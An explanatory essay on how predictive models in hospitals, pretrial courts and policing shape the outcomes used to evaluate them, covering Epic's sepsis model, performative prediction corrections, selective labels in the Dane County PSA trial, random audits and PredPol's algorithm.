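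The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance even when the patients and the scores stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on American hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, and 0.85 under a definition designed for public-health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

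Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic if organ function worsens around the time that staff take a culture and give antibiotics. This definition may set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A validation study would count an alert three hours before that onset as early, but the alert would come four hours after the clinicians, on average, wanted to start treatment.

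### Scores that rise after a doctor is suspicious

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders a blood culture. The score rises at 12:15 because the order is now in the patient's record, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 4 p.m. A validation study would count this as nearly four hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected an infection before the score rose.

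Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in about 77,000 Michigan hospitalisations. Using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.62, close to the 2021 result. Using only scores from before a blood culture order, they found 0.53, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The AUROC fell to 0.47 when they excluded every score that came after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. Random ranking would give 0.5, so the model did not help clinicians choose whom to examine before they suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, told reporters that some of the model's inputs probably encode the clinicians' own suspicion. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early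 sepsis detection* (2024), such data could make a model very accurate but enter the record too late to help.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Both findings could be correct. An alert that follows a doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment by reminding a busy team to start antibiotics. But the benefit would then come from the reminder, and a hospital could get the same benefit from a simple rule that sends an alert whenever somebody orders a blood culture.

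### The second version

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of Epic's predictive models. Three of them tested the sepsis model, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Two of these are the Michigan studies, so the review does not independently confirm their results. The third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Because results vary this much, the pooled AUROC is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. Patel and colleagues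 recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

All three sepsis studies tested version 1. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that the current sepsis model had passed an independent validation in 2026. Epic began work on that model, version 2, in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The Michigan results came out four months later, so they can't have prompted the project, though they may have influenced it. Version 2 is trained on Sepsis-3 cases, and each hospital can train it on its own patients.

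*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the validation Epic cited, covers 227,091 visits at four health systems that had replaced version 1 with version 2. The health systems kept calculating version 1 scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.82–0.92 for version 2 and 0.65–0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the PPV was 13–26% for version 2 and 7–14% for version 1.

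The 0.92 can't be fairly compared with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer study includes many short emergency visits, and a model can easily rank people who soon go home below people with sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, for example, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

Version 2 also did better before clinicians suspected sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, however, using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the old problem may persist in some hospitals.

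False alarms are still common. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The software needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded these patients, so the published sensitivity doesn't count them as missed. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 were still using version 1.

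Unlike the Mass General Brigham researchers, who hid the scores from clinicians, Wong and colleagues tested version 2 while staff were responding to its alerts. This could have made the model look more accurate. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of a drug, and an alert leads the doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics. The patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, in which case the alert counts as correct. Since staff saw only version 2's alerts, this effect would also favour version 2 over version 1.

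The researchers acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they point out that the sepsis rate didn't change when version 2 arrived and that staff were already used to sepsis alerts. The steady rate is weak evidence against this inflation because the alerts could have created some false cases and prevented a similar number of real ones. The silent test is more reassuring because its AUROC of 0.89 lies within the range that Wong and colleagues found, although the hospitals were different.

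### How a successful alert can seem to fail

The alert could also have made version 2 look less accurate than it is by preventing the illness it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on performative prediction and distinguishes self-negating (or self-defeating) predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted event, from self-fulfilling ones, which lead people to cause it.

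In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, the software flags 100, 40 of whom would deteriorate if nobody saw the alerts. Staff see the alerts, treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. Another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged.

| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
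| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The software predicts equally well in both columns, but the hospital has records only for the right-hand one. If the treatment had prevented all 40 deteriorations, the PPV and the sensitivity would both have been zero. A manager who trusted those figures might switch off an alert that was protecting 40 patients in every 1,000.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding Medical Interventions* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with real hospital data and an existing model for predicting deterioration. The simulation assumed that alerts led to extra treatment and that some of it worked. As the amount of treatment and its success rate increased, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though its true ability to predict deterioration had not changed. The AUROC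 fell below 0.5 because nearly all the remaining events were among patients with low scores.

The usual way to express this mathematically is to let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people use that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

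Here z is one case with its outcome, and ℓ measures the model's error on it. An ordinary test uses the same data for every model, whereas performative risk measures each model's error on the data that its own use produces. A hospital therefore can't calculate it for a new model from old records alone. A low performative risk also doesn't mean that patients are doing well, since a model's error can also fall because using the model makes its predictions come true.

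### Recovering the true figures

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses the hospital's altered records to estimate what the PPV would have been without the alert's effect:

true PPV = P(D|A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is deterioration and A is an alert. P(D|A) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate while the alert is in use, 0.20 in the example.
- P(A) is the share of all patients who are flagged, or 0.10.
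- M is the model. CE(M) is its causal effect, the share of all patients who deteriorate with the model in use minus the share who would have deteriorated without it. In the example this is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

The result is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, the true PPV. The formula divides by P(A) because CE(M) is an average over all 1,000 patients, while the alert changed outcomes only for the 100 it flagged. A similar formula corrects the sensitivity:

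true sensitivity = 1 − P(D|no alert) × P(no alert) ÷ [P(D) − CE(M)]

In the example, P(D|no alert) × P(no alert) is 0.02, because 20 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate without an alert. The denominator is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the true sensitivity is 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.06), or 67%.

CE(M) is hard to determine because nobody can observe how many patients would have deteriorated without the alert. A hospital could use the rate from the year before it installed the software, but then it must assume that nothing else has changed. The VHA's recorded event rate fell by a fifth in a single year for reasons nobody has established, and a hospital that saw a similar drop after installing an alert might wrongly credit the alert.

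Ansari and colleagues instead calculate CE(M) from the treatments. They multiply the share of patients who receive the treatment by its average effect on them, both before and after the alert arrives, and take the difference. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 5% to 9%, then:

CE(M) = (−0.5 × 0.09) − (−0.5 × 0.05) = −0.02

The correction works only if the estimated treatment effect is right. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who often do badly anyway, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes treatment look less effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, but no test on the same data can rule out an important unrecorded one. If they estimate the effect at 40 percentage points instead of 50, the corrected PPV is 36% instead of 40%. If the bias is large enough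 to make treatment look harmful, the correction lowers the PPV when it should raise it.

The method also assumes that the alert has no effect on patients it doesn't flag. This is doubtful on a busy ward, where a nurse who answers several alerts has less time for everyone else, and where the absence of an alert may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have worried. Ansari and colleagues argue that errors in the treatment effect matter little when intensive care is full, because an alert then changes who gets a bed but not how many patients get one. But if a flagged patient takes a bed that an unflagged patient would have had, the assumption fails. A hospital could check the assumption only by withholding some alerts.

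The researchers tested the formulas on a million simulated patients under 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected PPV was wrong by about 65% of its true value and the uncorrected sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the researchers designed the simulation themselves, and nobody has yet shown that the correction works in a real hospital.

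It also doesn't yet fit Epic's alert, because the formulas are for software that makes one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes. Another problem is that antibiotics might prevent sepsis but are also part of how Sepsis-3 defines it.

### When care is withheld from patients the software expects to die

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example of the opposite case. It involves ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering them ECMO and they die. The prediction looks correct, and a version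 of the model retrained on these deaths puts similar patients' chance of survival at 0%.

The hospital would have trouble finding its mistake. If the 9% estimate were right, a group of 30 such patients would have no survivors about 6% of the time, so even 30 deaths would not be strong evidence against it. ECMO may also have improved since the model's developers collected their data, but the hospital would have no recent results for these patients because none of them received ECMO.

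The same correction applies in principle. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to die, and 60 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment from the 100 and 95 die, the 35 extra deaths among 1,000 patients give a CE(M) of 0.035, which is now positive. The apparent PPV is 95%, but the true PPV is 0.95 − 0.035 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60.

A model that leads doctors to withhold useful care makes a more dangerous kind of error than the one in the sepsis example, because the model looks accurate and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate it. A sepsis alert that prevents deterioration looks inaccurate, so somebody will probably investigate, though they may wrongly switch it off.

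### Finding out what happens without the alert

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by running the model silently before staff see any alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. This doesn't take away any warnings that staff already had, and the software can't change the outcomes. But the results become outdated as patients and treatments change, and once the alerts are visible, the hospital can't repeat the test without hiding some of them.

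A holdout group provides the same evidence after installation, as long as the software keeps scoring the patients whose alerts the hospital withholds. The hospital then checks how many high-scoring patients deteriorate. In the ward example, the hospital would need about 96 flagged patients in the holdout group to estimate the 40% PPV to within 10 percentage points. About 19 of them would deteriorate because staff didn't see the alert.

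To reduce that number, the hospital could run a short randomised test once a year instead of a permanent one, but it would have to rely on other evidence between tests. It could also randomise whole wards rather than individual patients, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest for trials of prognostic models. This avoids the problem that an alert for one patient may make a doctor more watchful with the next. Such trials are expensive, however, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

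Randomisation can also show whether predictions affect outcomes in the first place. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose intervention testing, in which researchers assign predictions to cases at random and compare the outcomes. It has to be random because real predictions depend on the patient. People with high scores would deteriorate more often than people with low scores even if nobody ever saw the scores. For the simplest case, in which a prediction has the same effect on everyone, the researchers estimate the number of cases needed in each group as:

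N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two event rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. A hospital could use the same formula if it withheld genuine alerts at random, though it would be unlikely to send false ones. If 40% of flagged patients deteriorate without the alert and 20% with it, N is about 41 patients per group. If the alert only reduces the rate from 40% to 38%, N is about 4,570. With N patients per group, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many. The test can also miss an alert that helps some patients and harms others, because the effects may cancel out.

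Causal adjustment lets every patient's alerts continue, but it replaces the missing evidence with assumptions. A simpler version adds treatment to the model as another input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse, because doctors give sicker patients more treatment and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, which would at least give doctors the information they need before withholding ECMO. These models also depend on good data about treatment effects, ideally from randomised trials.

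A hospital could instead ignore the model's accuracy and monitor only deaths, intensive-care admissions or the time to treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) shows that treatment can get faster even when a model is less accurate than its vendor reported. After two emergency departments introduced the model, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the result for antibiotics was borderline. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children with sepsis) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be chance. The study compared two periods, so something other than the model may have caused the faster treatment. Outcomes that don't improve are equally hard to interpret, because the staff may have ignored a good alert or had no effective treatment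 to offer.

Withholding alerts may harm the patients in the holdout group. Ansari and colleagues consider this especially serious once an alert is part of normal care, because patients without one may also lose their fair share of staff attention. A hospital that already knew how effective the alert was would struggle to justify the 19 preventable deteriorations in the ward example.

But hospitals seldom know this. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the rush to install prognostic models on the assumption that they carry no risk. False alarms can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and they make staff less likely to respond to the next alert. At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, patients in a holdout group would have gone without an alert that was right 12% of the time and missed two-thirds of cases. When it is uncertain whether an alert helps or harms, withholding it for some patients for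 a few weeks is no less ethical than using it for everyone, as long as the hospital sets a limit on the test and stops early if one group does clearly worse.

The objection becomes stronger once a trial has shown that the alert helps. Even then, a hospital can randomise patients between the old and new versions when it replaces the software. The four health systems in the 2026 validation switched everyone to version 2, and Wong and colleagues say that silent testing of both versions wasn't feasible because staff depended on the alerts. Randomising between the versions would have left every patient with a working alert system. Some patients in the version 1 group would have scored high only on version 2. Staff would not have seen an alert for them, so their outcomes would have shown how often version 2 is right when nobody acts on it.

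## Pretrial risk scores: outcomes that are never seen

A court that acts on a pretrial risk score may have no outcome to record. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether he would have come to court or committed a crime if released. A sepsis alert can also change what happens to a patient, but the hospital still records whether the patient deteriorated.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person while the case is pending, and on what conditions. One tool for this decision is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court and new criminal activity, and a flag for new violent crime. The *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, by Harvard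 Law School's Access to Justice Lab, explains that the scores rank risk among people released after an arrest. If released people with a 6 missed court no more often than released people with a 1, that would count against the ranking. For new crime, the usual evidence is a rearrest, which is only a proxy. People who are detained provide no evidence for or against the ranking, whatever their scores.

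Researchers call it the selective labels problem when records contain outcomes only for cases that somebody decided in a particular way. Liu and colleagues write that past bail decisions censor the outcomes the scores are meant to predict.

### How much the missing outcomes could hide

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 60, and 12 of the 60 fail to appear or are rearrested ("fail", for short). If none of the 40 detained defendants would have failed, the rate with everyone released would have been 12%. If all 40 would have failed, it would have been 52%. The records are compatible with any figure between the two:

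lowest rate = share released who failed

highest rate = share released who failed + share detained

The width of this range equals the share of defendants detained, here 40 percentage points. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow it. With a million defendants and the same proportions, the range would still be 12% to 52%.

The problem is worse for the people the score rates as dangerous, because judges tend to detain them. Suppose 30 of the 100 have high scores. The judge detains 25 of them, and 2 of the 5 she releases fail. The PPV could then be anywhere from 7% (2 of 30) to 90% (27 of 30). Of the 70 with lower scores, she detains 15, and 10 of the other 55 fail, so the failure rate if all 70 were released could be anywhere from 14% to 36%. The records are therefore consistent with either an excellent score or one that ranks people backwards.

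An analyst could fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have failed as often as released ones with similar records. In the simplest version, 12 of the 60 released defendants failed, so the analyst assumes a 20% failure rate for everyone. But judges know things the records leave out, such as what the police officer wrote about the arrest or whether the defendant has a job. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this private information gives misleading evaluations. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), in its review of earlier work, describes another approach, which is to assume failure for anyone whom several decision-makers would consistently have refused.

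No data from the same court can show which assumption is right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about every existing method for filling in the missing labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. When judges act on information outside the records, the paper gives a range of possible answers for certain ways of weighing errors.

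### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and some courts assign cases to them almost at random. Suppose a second judge in the same court receives a similar mix of defendants but releases 90 of every 100, and 22 of the 90 fail. If she had released all 100, between 22% and 32% would have failed. Because the mix is similar, that range also applies to the strict judge's defendants, which reduces the uncertainty from 40 points to 10.

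This comparison requires that cases be assigned to judges close to randomly. A court that sends violent cases to its most experienced judge would invalidate it. The comparison also requires that judges affect outcomes only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders weekly check-ins, her defendants may appear in court more often for that reason.

To get a single failure rate for all 100 defendants, an analyst has to extrapolate. The lenient judge released 30 more people than the strict one and had 10 more failures, a rate of 33%, compared with 20% among the strict judge's releases. If the remaining 10 defendants would also fail at 33%, the rate for all 100 is about 25%. But even the lenient judge wouldn't release these 10, so they may be much riskier. The calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. Otherwise, the 33% isn't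 the failure rate of a real group of marginal defendants. The assumption fails if, for example, the lenient judge is softer on drug charges but harder on domestic violence.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the same differences between judges to compare a predictive model with human decisions. Its method, called contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are all on record. The analyst removes those with the highest risk scores, as if the court had detained them, until as many remain as a stricter judge released. The analyst then compares failures in the remaining group with failures among the defendants the stricter judge released.

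| | Released, of 100 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 | 12 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 22 |
| Lenient judge's releases without the 30 highest scores | 60 | 8 |

In this example, 14 of the 30 people removed had failed, which leaves 8 failures, compared with 12 for the strict judge. The comparison doesn't require guessing what detained people would have done if released, even though the judges had information that the model lacked.

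The bottom row describes a lenient judge and a score working together, because the judge had already detained 10 people, some of whom the score alone might have released. If it had released five of those ten in place of five others, and all five had failed, its total could have been 13, worse than the strict judge's. Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, and it needs many of that judge's cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome.

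In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions that relied partly on such assignment. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They recognised that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime specifically or racial inequity. The figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm's ranking decides who goes to jail. In practice courts give the score to a judge, who may ignore it, so researchers also had to test how judges use it.

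### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to such a test. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in the criminal justice system. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for every case. For even-numbered cases, they printed the scores for the judge, along with a recommendation from a formula called the Decision Making Framework. Judges in odd-numbered cases got no printout. Prosecutors could not influence a case's number, because only the clerk knew which numbers were pending.

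The official at these hearings is a court commissioner, though most of the papers say "judge". The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to leave jail. This choice does not fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay cash bail, and a person with a signature bond may be held at the request of another authority, such as immigration.

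*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results after a two-year follow-up. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of the PSA group engaged in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

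Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, bail may deter very few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people, so even a perfect score could improve little. Second, the PSA may have ranked risk poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score.

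Selective labels weaken the evidence that the score ranks people poorly. Suppose 50 of 100 people with the highest score would miss court if released, and commissioners' decisions keep 30 of the 100 in jail, 25 of whom would have missed court. Then 25 of the 70 people released will miss court, a rate of 36% instead of 50%, and the score will look much weaker than it is. The distortion in Dane County was probably smaller, since about three-quarters of defendants received signature bonds and some of the rest paid their bail, but it could account for part of the flatness.

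### Did the score improve the decisions?

A trial can show no change in crime even if the commissioner made better decisions, for example by requiring bail from fewer people who didn't need it. Two teams with overlapping members looked for such an improvement in interim data from 1,891 first hearings, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judge each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A decision is a false negative if the person is given a signature bond and then rearrested, and a false positive if the person is given cash bail but would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. The trial records every false negative, but nobody can count the false positives, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it.

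Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in false positives without counting them. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Some of these people received a signature bond, which makes them visible true negatives, and the rest received cash bail and are hidden false positives. The two shares add up to the same total in each group, so any rise in true negatives means an equal fall in false positives:

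FP(with PSA) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with PSA)

(The journal version prints this equation with the sign reversed. The preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), has it right.)

The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new criminal activity show how this works.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
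| Signature bond, none | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points. True negatives rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. The overall error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the PSA, although nobody knows the error rate in either group. A simple 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a 9-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' characteristics and describe their estimates as relatively precise, but they also find no significant change in the overall error rate, false negatives or false positives.

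The same counts give bounds for a real court. If everyone had received a signature bond, the rate of new criminal activity would have been between 22.4% and 47.6% in the group without the PSA, and between 21.3% and 46.9% in the group with it. Since the two groups differ only by chance, the true rate should lie in both ranges, so between 22.4% and 46.9%. The trial hardly narrowed the range because the commissioner required cash bail about equally often in both groups.

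### The score on its own

The PSA never decided cases alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues can partly work out how it would have done. When the commissioner and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the difference in their error rates. In the group without the printout, they disagreed in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known and shows which was right. In the other 89, the commissioner required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. Each of those 89 cases could count for or against the PSA, so the possible difference in error rates spans a range of 2 × 89 ÷ 943, or about 19 percentage points. Combining both groups of the trial narrows this range somewhat.

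Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would have produced more false positives than the commissioner. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new criminal activity, the commissioner did better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed offender. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and they found no ratio from 0.01 to 100 at which the PSA did better. The abstract's statement that replacing the judge gives worse classification is therefore a little strong for this outcome, although the preprint reports a significantly higher overall error rate for the PSA on missed court dates and violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same inputs as the PSA.

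Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reach a less favorable conclusion about judges. In the bail system they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies differ in their courts, algorithms and measures of error. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova's team measures misconduct among released defendants, while their own measure also counts unnecessary bail as an error. The Dane County commissioner mostly overrode the PSA to be more lenient, and the benefit of that leniency shows up only in a measure that counts unnecessary bail.

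### What the trial could not identify

Judging bail decisions by what would happen under a signature bond is questionable, because some people would be rearrested whether or not they had to post bail. The method counts cash bail as the correct decision for them, although it doesn't prevent the rearrest. In the group without the PSA, 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail engaged in new criminal activity.

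Imai and colleagues try to separate these people from the ones for whom bail makes a difference. They divide defendants into those who would not offend under either decision (safe), those who would offend under both (risky), and those who would offend only if released (preventable). Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, so the researchers must assume that the recorded data capture whatever influenced both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Because the commissioner also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's work and family, they test how sensitive their results are to this assumption. They find that the PSA had little overall effect, with hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

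Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption, but their method requires that the printout affect behaviour only through the choice between signature bond and cash bail. The Decision Making Framework also recommended a level of supervision, which the analysis leaves out. If commissioners followed that advice, a signature bond with the PSA could mean closer monitoring than a signature bond without it. The share of people who would stay out of trouble would then differ between the two groups, and the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

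Commissioners also handled cases both with and without a PSA printout. One who had read hundreds of printouts might start to weigh criminal history as the PSA does even when no printout was provided, and the trial would then underestimate the tool's effect. The researchers reduced this risk by analysing only each defendant's first case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges with biased responses to the score, and measures how far the estimated effect moves from the original estimate.

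The county ended randomization before the trial's results were in. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report came four years later. Without a comparison group, the county could no longer tell whether the tool's effect had changed. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes the trial and still refers to the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow. The county has since joined a planning project that promises clear goals and performance metrics, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial data to look for new scoring rules that would, with high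 probability, do better than the existing ones.

### Checking some cases at random

Tax authorities have a similar problem, because they learn whether a return is correct only if they audit it, and they mostly audit returns that look suspicious. But they can also audit a few at random. The US Internal Revenue Service does this through its National Research Program, and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the scores it uses to select returns for ordinary audits.

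Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns. Its software flags 1,000, and auditors find errors in 400 of them. Without any other audits, the share of all returns with errors could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. The office then audits 300 of the 9,000 unflagged returns, chosen at random, and finds errors in 15, or 5%. At that rate, about 450 of the unflagged returns have errors, which brings the total to about 850. The software's sensitivity is therefore about 400 ÷ 850, or 47%. Allowing for chance, the share of returns with errors is between about 6% and 11%, and the sensitivity is between about 37% and 64%.

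The sample must be random, because if auditors chose the 300 returns that seemed most doubtful, they would overestimate the errors among the rest. When the office retrains its software, it should count each randomly audited return 30 times (9,000 ÷ 300), or the training data will contain far too few ordinary taxpayers. Even a random audit can't reveal income that auditors have no way to find, so the true error rate may be higher.

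A court could in principle do the same by releasing, at random, some defendants it would otherwise detain. If 30% of them would miss court or be rearrested, it would have to release about 80 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 24 of the 80 would do one or the other. An audit takes some time and paperwork and uncovers an error the taxpayer has already made, whereas a release can lead to a new crime, whose victim would not have agreed to take part in the study. By law, judges must also consider the risks and circumstances of the person before them, which they would not be doing if they chose at random. Detaining people at random would be no better, since it would take away their liberty and yield no outcomes.

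Courts can still randomise less drastic measures. Dane County randomised whether the commissioner received the risk score and left the decision with the commissioner. A court could also randomise who gets extra help, such as reminders of court dates, or let chance decide borderline cases in which the judge considers either decision reasonable. Randomising borderline cases would reveal some of the missing outcomes, but only for those defendants. For defendants whom every judge would detain, the failure rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

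## Predictive policing: a system that shapes its own data

A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Police usually still get some records from a street they don't patrol, because residents report burglaries and stolen cars, but they have no record of the drug deals an officer might have seen there. Meanwhile, officers keep adding records from the streets they do patrol. If software uses these records to choose the next patrols, a small difference in recorded crime between two places can last or grow even when both have the same amount of actual crime.

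### How the software chooses places

The best-known product of this kind is PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. According to the AI Incident Database, more than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to patrol decisions that it directed between 2018 and 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the algorithm, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the crime rate in each box at time t:

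rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-term rate, estimated from the past 365 days of records. Each crime recorded in the box at time tᵢ raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. In the model, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. In the Los Angeles trials, the software ranked the boxes every morning, and officers received a printed map of the top 20 for their shift.

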